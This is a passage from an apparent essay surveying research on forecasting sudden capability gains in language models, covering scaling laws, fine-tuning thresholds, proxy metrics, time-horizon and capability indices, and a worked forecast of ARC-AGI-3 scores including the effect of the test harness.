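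Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, none of these networks set off the alarm. But in a language he designed so that attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in either language.

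The delay between alarm and gain did not stay fixed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, for instance, more than doubled it. The ratio of the gain's step to the alarm's step was steadier, at about 1.19. He then forecast that this ratio would be between 1.11 and 1.36 at a new learning rate, and it was in all five runs. Under this rule, if the alarm comes at step 5,000, the gain should come between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

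This is much better evidence for forecasting than a progress measure found afterwards. But it is the work of one person, who registered the predictions in his own public repository, and it covers one capability in small networks. The forecasts worked because other researchers had already reverse-engineered the mechanism. As Howe acknowledges, most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor.

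### Gains that nobody has named

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for sudden gains without deciding beforehand what the model is learning. They take checkpoints from a training run and find the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply. They then split each example's change in loss into contributions from movement along each direction, and group examples whose contributions change at the same time.

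They tried this on a model that had learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. The new method also picked out the examples that require carrying, although nobody had specified carrying in advance. But the directions come from checkpoints throughout a finished run, so the method finds gains that have already happened.

Howe tried to forecast grokking with a more general signal, which didn't require labelled answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on fresh runs it raised false alarms in networks that never generalised. It was responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training rather than to an approaching gain.

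A convincing test of whether a named capability can be forecast would resemble Howe's. Before training, the forecaster would write down the signal, the alarm level and the definition of success. The test would include runs in which the capability cannot form and runs in which its precursor is useful for something else. The forecasts would have to beat simple alternatives, such as watching the loss or always guessing the usual date.

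To predict a capability that nobody has named yet, researchers could apply the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues to only the first half of a training run. They would publish which groups of examples they expected to show a sudden fall in loss, and when, and then finish the training. Groups that never improved would count as failed predictions. Other people could then try to work out what the examples in each group had in common, and design a separate test for it. Researchers might therefore correctly predict that a model was about to improve suddenly on particular examples before anyone could say what capability it was gaining.

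## How far ahead small models show what larger ones will do

Howe's warnings came partway through a training run. A developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger model needs a forecast before the run begins, and the main evidence available is how smaller models behave. The usual method has three steps:

1. Train several small models and fit the scaling law for loss against compute.
2. Test the same models on the task and fit a curve that converts loss into a score.
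3. Use the scaling law to predict the large model's loss, then read the score for that loss off the second curve.

In the earlier made-up example, runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute had losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78, and the predicted loss at 10,000 units was 2.32. Suppose these three models get 12%, 18% and 25% of a set of sums right. The curve 4e^(−L), where L is the loss, passes through all three scores and predicts 39% for the large model. A straight line through the last two scores predicts 35%. If the scaling law has no floor, the predicted loss is 2.21 instead of 2.32, and the curve gives 44%. The forecaster has to choose one formula to predict loss from compute and another to predict the score from loss, and a poor choice of either changes the result.

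The best-known success of this kind is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's score on short programming problems, described in its 2023 technical report. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists it among the early attempts to predict scores directly from model size, data or compute, without using loss. According to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in compute. But the smaller models already had some success at the task, so OpenAI only had to predict how fast the score would rise, which is much easier than predicting when a score will start to rise.

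### Why loss can be a better guide than size

A model's size doesn't indicate how much text it was trained on. LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute, because Meta used more text and filtered it better. Loss reflects both size and training, so it should be a better guide than size to what a model can do.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* first tested this on its three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, then on 28 others with 300 million to 6 billion. Du and colleagues trained each of these others from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. On 12 tasks in English and Chinese, models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This was not guaranteed, because training loss averages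 over every token in every document, while a task score depends on a few tokens in the answers.

On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these four, the first three models began to improve only once their loss had fallen to about 2.2. The other 28 models stayed close to chance on all four, so someone forecasting from those models alone would have had no trend to extrapolate.

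A loss of 2.2 has no special meaning outside that experiment. Du and colleagues used the same text, the same tokens and the same architecture throughout, and a model trained on easier text would reach 2.2 sooner without being more capable. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which of these conditions matter. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared each model's loss on ordinary text, Lₓ, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y. The two nearly always followed the formula

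L_y = K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are constants to fit. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing model size, the length of text a model can read at once, or the optimiser settings made little or no difference. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, made only a slight one. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it a little.

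A forecaster can apply a curve from small models to a large one with a different design, provided that the training text stays the same. This restriction is serious because better text is one of the main ways developers improve their models. The curve also predicts the loss on the answers rather than the score. On a difficult set of science questions, the Mamba models never did better than chance, yet their loss followed the curve as closely as it did on other tasks. A forecaster would have been wrong to infer from that smooth curve that the score was about to rise.

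### Predicting a threshold that no model has reached

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast tasks on which every available model still scores at chance. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models that had only seen a few examples in their input, and using more fine-tuning data moved the threshold further. The method works like this:

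1. Take checkpoints from the training of a small model that scores at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, going down to a few hundred examples, and test them.
3. Describe the scores for each amount of data, D, as a flat line that turns upwards at a threshold loss E. The formula is A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where B is the score before the threshold and A is how steeply the score rises after it.
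4. Fit a curve for how the threshold moves with the amount of data: E(D) = k(log D)^α + C. (In practice, the researchers fitted this and the previous formula together.)
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt, which stands for no fine-tuning at all. This gives the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

Fine-tuning resembles the Idaho team's direct selection of bacteria for feeding on citrate. In both cases, selecting or training for one ability made it appear much earlier than it otherwise would have. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect in language models. It might speed up a change already under way inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already had.

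They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, a set of everyday-knowledge questions called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curves to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and lowering the loss by 0.1 nats means the model gives correct tokens about 10% more probability on average.

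The researchers tested how early the forecasts could have been made by repeating them without the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the forecast still succeeded when the first model past the threshold had used up to 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

These figures probably make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. The researchers already had the larger models' results, and they compared different formulas for the threshold on the same four tasks. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another, made from weaker checkpoints, had succeeded. The researchers counted the success, so 3.9 is the best reach they found rather than a reliable one.

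The researchers also used the method to forecast a result they did not already know. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta had no LLaMA 2 model that large.

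The APPS forecast does help to show how generous the 0.1-nat margin is. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model, and the researchers converted this into a model 4.6 times as large. At that rate, 0.1 nats is worth nearly a threefold increase in size. The loss of smaller models falls faster as they grow, so the margin would be narrower in the four main tests, but it is still large compared with a reach of two to four times. (Many of the actual errors were well below 0.1 nats.)

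### Turning compute into months

These forecasts give less warning when compute grows faster. If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a forecast for models trained with r times as much compute gives log r / log g years of warning. If compute grows fivefold each year, forecasting to four times as much compute gives about ten months of warning, and forecasting to twice as much gives about five.

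| Task | Reach in compute | Warning at 3× a year | Warning at 5× a year | Warning at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 16 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Snell and colleagues measured reach only in compute. The fivefold rate used to convert it to time is an assumption about how quickly developers will increase their spending and improve their chips. The conversion also assumes that developers will keep using similar text and methods. If they find a way to get the same loss with half the compute, models will cross the threshold sooner than the table shows.

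Compute grows in jumps from one model to the next. If a developer's next model uses ten times as much compute as its last, a forecast that extends to four times the last model's compute covers only part of the gap, so the new model could pass a threshold that was out of range when training began. Outsiders get even less warning, because the largest existing model might already have the ability. If the best model available to them used a quarter of that model's compute, they would get almost no warning on MMLU and none on CommonsenseQA.

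If compute grows fivefold a year, OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation would cover more than four years of growth. When the small models have not yet started to succeed, a forecast reaches only about ten months ahead instead of four years.

If a few hundred examples are enough to give a current model the ability, anyone who can fine-tune that model can use the ability now. The table gives the number of months of warning before models show it without fine-tuning.

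### Tasks without a usable curve

Even when small models score above chance on a task, their scores can be a poor guide to how larger models will do. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had proposed a simple exponential curve from loss to score. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit the curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

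The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, and another set would give a different figure. But the tasks included several of the most widely used tests of language models.

The same task can also follow a smooth curve in one laboratory and not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in the other, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models all had similar losses, which is easy to fix by including a wider range of models. The CommonsenseQA result is more worrying, because few forecasters would expect the number of options to change the trend as well as the level of the scores.

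Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama scored higher than models trained on another, called C4, when both had the same loss on C4 text. When the researchers compared the same models and test scores at equal loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher.

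A more flexible method may predict scores on some of the tasks where a simple formula fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the training histories of published models. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This suggests that some of the irregular tasks follow patterns that also occur in other models. But the average could hide large errors on the few tasks where scores rise suddenly, which are the ones forecasters most need to predict correctly.

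### Hundreds of runs to find one law

Small models sometimes give misleading predictions because their developers chose poor hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. For each model size, they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best.

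| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore include at least one good configuration about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A researcher who tries only a few settings will usually make the smallest models look worse than they are, which distorts the slope of the curve. Differences between random seeds add further noise.

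This is encouraging for anyone with enough compute for the search, including many university laboratories. One run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. The result also means that some past failures of small-scale forecasts may have come from poor tuning, in which case the largest model was more predictable than it seemed.

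A law that fits the data well can still forecast poorly far beyond it. The researchers fitted the law to several different samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely over those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because they gave very different estimates of the floor. The same problem affected a comparison of two transformer designs, which differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. The design that was worse at small sizes seemed likely to win eventually if each design had its own floor, but it stayed behind if both had the same one. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

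Lourie and colleagues recommend using small-scale experiments to choose between designs trained on the same text, not to predict capabilities. A developer who only wants a better model can pick the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what the model will be able to do at that loss.

### Better signals than average loss

Several groups have looked for a measurement that is as smooth as loss but more relevant to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the model an expert's written solution and examined the model's prediction at each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the expert's steps. They recorded, for example, whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five choices and how uncertain the prediction was. They combined ten such measurements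 with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 candidate proxy metrics.

They then used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. For each test they chose a proxy metric using only the early checkpoints. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

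The errors behind these averages varied a lot between tests. On a test of choosing how a description continues, the forecast from the proxy was wrong by 0.3 points and the forecast from loss by 9.4. But on a set of elementary science questions, the proxy was wrong by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The proxy was the most accurate method on only five of the ten tests, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which five. The experiment also followed a single model through one training run, so it shows how to predict the result of training a model for longer, not of training a larger one. The 18-fold reach therefore can't be converted into months as the earlier figures can. Patel and colleagues did not try the method on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

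Tool use, which means calling other programs such as a search engine or a calculator, is closer to what agents do, but small models usually can't do it without extra training. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, looked for easier tasks that could stand in for it. They started with 42 candidates and used the scores of 34 existing models to find which tasks correlated with skill at using tools. They also preferred tasks where training on different text changed scores much more than chance differences in training did. Reading comprehension did well by this second standard.

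The researchers trained six models in different ways at each of two sizes, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used the proxy tasks to rank each six before fine-tuning them to use tools. Six models make 15 pairs. At the end of the main training, ranking by the proxy tasks put zero to two pairs in the wrong order, depending on the model size and the tool-use test. Ranking by loss on ordinary text got 6 to 10 pairs wrong, and extrapolating a scaling law got 8 to 11 wrong, which is worse than the 7.5 expected from guessing.

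After about a seventh of the training text, the proxy method got 3 to 5 pairs wrong. Three of these errors were unavoidable, because the two models in each pair had been trained identically up to that point and would differ only in how the learning rate fell near the end. The method made no other errors on the 7-billion-parameter models.

This is a good result for a developer choosing between training methods, but the final scores were close. On one of the tool-use tests, the six smaller models all scored between 21.9 and 23.9, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with other seeds, so some of the differences may have been luck. The method ranks models but does not predict when any of them will learn to use tools. Choosing the proxy tasks also required other models that could already use tools, so the method could not have forecast the first model to do so.

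### Training after pretraining

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model, which can include training on examples of following instructions and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to outputs that earned a reward, such as a correct final answer to a maths problem. Post-training in effect changes the training data, so given Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result, there is no reason to expect the earlier curve relating loss to score to still hold.

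Ordinary loss is a poor predictor of how well post-trained models perform. Patel and colleagues used it to rank 18 models with various kinds of post-training on six difficult tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The rankings scored 0.36 on average, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation to it. A combination of their proxy metrics scored 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose it.

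In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) accept that post-training varies and ask how good its results can be for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 7,000 models and, for each amount of compute, estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed. These estimates form an S-shaped boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is at 54% on a set of competition maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

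The researchers checked whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and comparing it with models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less precise than it sounds, because the two points refer to the share of models, not to their scores. A boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points over all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one. The comparison also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had used, so it tested whether the boundary holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

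The boundary rose over time on competition maths. The researchers estimated that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach went from about 3% to about 94% between 2022 and 2026. On a harder version of MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain in maths may have come from longer pretraining on better text, since the comparison held only model size fixed. But models fresh from pretraining scored far below the boundary in maths and close to it on the knowledge test, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the difference. A forecast from pretraining alone should therefore be more reliable for knowledge than for reasoning.

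Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to forecast because its results depend on what developers choose to reward and how long they train, neither of which can be read from the pretraining loss. Patel and colleagues did extrapolate their proxy metrics through the post-training of one reasoning model, to nearly twice the training compute, with an average error of 3.8% of each metric's range. That is a short extrapolation, and they forecast the metric rather than the test score, but the result suggests that post-training may have regular trends of its own.

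Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, adds another unknown. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can check each answer. With one attempt the model will probably fail, but with 50 it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, even though its pretraining loss is the same. Anyone forecasting that a model will solve such problems therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets and how long it can spend on each. Otherwise, two people could test the same model and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

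Snell and colleagues' method might extend to these conditions. A developer could give several small models the same amount of reinforcement learning and the same number of attempts, then vary both amounts to see how the threshold changes. This would need checkpoints from throughout training, which companies seldom release for their largest models. Patel and colleagues used OLMo because its developers publish checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. For most other models, outside forecasters have to work from published scores.

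## How forecasters anticipate sudden gains from public evidence

People outside an AI company usually learn what a model can do only when the company releases it. They have its test scores, its release date and the same information about earlier models, but no checkpoints and often no reliable figure for compute. With such limited evidence, they can extrapolate a broad measure of progress, fit a curve to a single benchmark, look up how often jumps have happened before, or ask people with a good forecasting record.

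### Extrapolating a broad measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026), introducing a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, reports that the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled about every 89 days.

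Even when the horizon doubles steadily, the success rate on any particular task follows an S-shaped curve. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 20% of four-hour tasks. The next four doublings raise this to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. They would take more than two years at the older rate and take about a year at the newer one. A forecaster who knew only the score on four-hour tasks might mistake the middle of this rise for a sudden jump.

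The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, and the gap between the two determines how well the model is expected to do on that benchmark. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year.

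A straight line through either measure gives a jump no probability. To allow for jumps, a forecaster has to look at how far earlier models departed from the line and consider that the slope may change. Epoch AI found that its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. Epoch connects both changes with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, though the first of those models came out five months after the April change.

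### Curves, precedents and opinions

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters often fit an S-curve to it. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so it handles a rapid rise there well. It is less useful near the bottom, where scores that will take off next month look nearly the same as scores that will stay flat for years. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their S-shaped boundary with a more flexible curve, but it predicted later models slightly less well. They also warn that a new kind of training method or architecture could raise the whole curve. Forecasters would notice this only after it had happened, when newer models beat the predicted limit more often than expected.

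The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common jumps are. AI Impacts, a research group, measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It looked at 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, and found that 12 contained at least one jump of more than a century. The group had chosen many of the trends because it suspected a jump, so the roughly one-in-three share overstates how common such jumps are in ordinary trends.

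By the same measure, even the jump that came with reasoning models was small. Epoch's record rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Less than three months later, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat the record by 6.6 points. This put it about two years ahead of the trend, far short of a century.

The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, scored 0.43%. In July 2026, three months after that, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In percentage points, Opus 5 reached its score about 23 years earlier than the rate of improvement between the two OpenAI models implied. It was only about one year early when measured in the logarithm of the odds (the ratio of success to failure), which is the natural scale for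 an S-curve. Two scores this close to zero can't give a reliable rate, but more data would not make the two scales agree. A base rate of jumps is therefore of little use until the forecaster has chosen a scale and a minimum size.

Forecasting panels and prediction markets can use evidence that doesn't fit in a formula, such as rumours about a new training method. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%.

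The median, the usual summary of a panel's forecasts, can hide a jump that many members expect. If three in five members think a benchmark score will stay near 3% and the other two in five think it will leap to 60%, the median forecast is about 3%. Organisers can avoid this by also asking for the probability that the score will exceed some level, the kind of question used in prediction markets.

### A worked forecast

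Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, rose from near zero to nearly full marks within months. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder, people with no preparation solved all 135 game environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, with a best score of 0.37%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later credited Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models, so there was still no sign of progress.

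Suppose that in early May 2026 someone wanted to forecast the best score in early September. They would first have to specify the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines, for instance, what the model can remember between moves. If they chose ARC Prize's own harness, they could proceed like this:

1. **Extend the index.** Epoch's record was then 161.7, for GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 or 15 points a year, it would reach about 167 by early September.
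2. **Convert the index into a score.** GPT-5.4 had an index of 156.5 and GPT-5.5 had 158.7. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores imply that the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.26 for each index point. About eight more points would multiply the odds by nearly seven, for a score of about 3%.
3. **Count past jumps.** From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5 Pro, Epoch's record rose in 12 steps. Two were larger than five points, so the next record-setting model had roughly a one-in-six chance of making a jump.
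4. **Allow for several models.** New records had come about every eight weeks, so two or three were likely by September. The chance of at least one jump would be 31% with two and 42% with three. A model could also leap on this benchmark without setting an overall record, which is a reason to round up to 40%.
5. **Combine the cases.** Without a jump, the score would probably stay between 1% and 10%. With one, it could be almost anywhere, so the forecaster might spread the probability evenly from 10% to 90%.

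| Best score in early September | If there is no jump (60%) | If there is a jump (40%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| 1–10% | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| 10–50% | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 50% | 20% |

The forecast would therefore be this distribution, with a median just under 10%, and a separate 17% chance that the next record-setting model would make the jump. Several of the numbers rest on judgement, especially the assumption that a large step in the index is evidence about a leap on one benchmark. Anyone who reconstructs the forecast now also knows the result, so the reconstruction illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

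On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. The combined forecast put a 20% probability on scores above 50%, so the surprise would have been 2.3 bits. For someone who trusted the S-curve and put the probability at 1%, it would have been 6.6 bits.

The forecast did fairly well, though partly for the wrong reason. Its base rate came from steps in the index, but the index made no large step that summer. The leap came in July from Claude Opus 5, whose index of 161.6 was slightly below the record GPT-5.5 Pro had set in April. That index was only 2.9 points above GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. The forecast's success depended on its allowance for models that set no overall record, which was a guess.

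### The choice of harness

On the same day, ARC Prize also scored Astra at 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, more than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.

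Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before it acts, also mattered. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% score to the harness and reports that five metrics changed after the launch. The headline is a little too strong, because the harness couldn't have produced that score with a model that understood nothing about the games. But it is fair to object to comparing the score with those from March, because some of the apparent jump would come from the change of harness. If a forecast doesn't specify the harness and the effort setting, two people could settle it differently on the same day.

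Later results leave little room for further progress on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The nine models with ARC-AGI-3 scores listed between 7 October and 17 November all scored either below 6% or above 97%. The low scorers include smaller and cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. A forecast of "about 50%" for a typical new model would have been wrong for all nine. Similarly, an average over Zhao and colleagues' addition runs describes hardly any single run.

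### The record on other measures

Epoch's index has been much easier to forecast, but only when forecasters started the trend line at the right point. The table shows the values for September 2026 predicted by straight lines through three pairs of models.

| Models used to draw the line | Slope in points a year | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 | 137 |
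| o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) | 23 | 182 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 | 166 |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Astra at 166, and another Epoch page puts it at 167. The index therefore rose by about 15 or 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, close to its earlier trend, and the third line was almost exactly right. The first line was far too slow, because o1-mini reached 137 within three months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. The second was far too fast, because it extended the rate of a jump as if that rate would continue. Epoch revises its figures for old models as new scores come in, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.

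Horizons grew faster than METR's original trend, in which they doubled every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The original trend would have given about 3.4 hours a year later, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which means the horizon had doubled about every 97 days.

A newer forecast of the same kind failed faster, within five months of its latest data. *Think Fast*, a study of how long a task models can complete without writing out any reasoning, used data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) estimates that Astra's horizon was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes in September 2026. The uncertainty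 is large, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only maths problems.

Experts have often underestimated progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the best model in 2026 to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33% on one set of them. The sets differ in difficulty, so this isn't quite the result the experts were asked to forecast, but the gap is large. Forecasts became more accurate in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran for real money, according to CSET. In 2021 the forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022, but a year later their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. One year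 is too little to show that they had learned to expect jumps, since progress in 2023 may just have been more regular.

Other forecasters have expected progress much too soon, especially when predicting that machines would do whole jobs. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to establish deep learning, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. By 2021 software could match radiologists at some narrow scan-reading tasks, but it couldn't do the rest of their work.

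The errors seem to depend on what people were forecasting. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low, while Simon and Hinton expected too much of machines in practical work. These are only a few examples, and people remember the most striking failures. Still, a forecaster who raises every estimate because experts were too cautious about LiveCodeBench could easily be too confident about radiology. CSET also notes that predicting how benchmark results turn into practical effects may be harder than predicting the results.

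### Jumps hidden by an average

One objection to relying on Epoch's index is that it looks smooth only because averaging hides jumps on individual tests, as a language model's total loss may hide the sudden arrival of separate skills. If 40 tests each went from 0% to 100% overnight on different dates, their average would never rise by more than 2.5 percentage points at a time.

Opus 5 led GPT-5.5 by 30 points on ARC-AGI-3, even though their index values differed by only 2.9 points and the uncertainty ranges of those values overlapped. A single index value also hides how much a model's ability varies between areas. Epoch gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

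A more recent example comes from robotics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations among many other improvements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which the model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 27.6%, and Astra 29.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, a software benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 13.6 points higher than Fable 5.1. Someone who had correctly forecast the overall improvement would have had no reason to expect a much larger gain in robotics. The article adds that the model's new robotic skills extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

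Some apparent jumps in single benchmarks, however, come from looking at too few models. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88% later in the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came between them and scored about 75%. The rise was still fast, but most of it happened before Fable 5, and someone who followed only Anthropic's models would have thought it all came with Fable 5.

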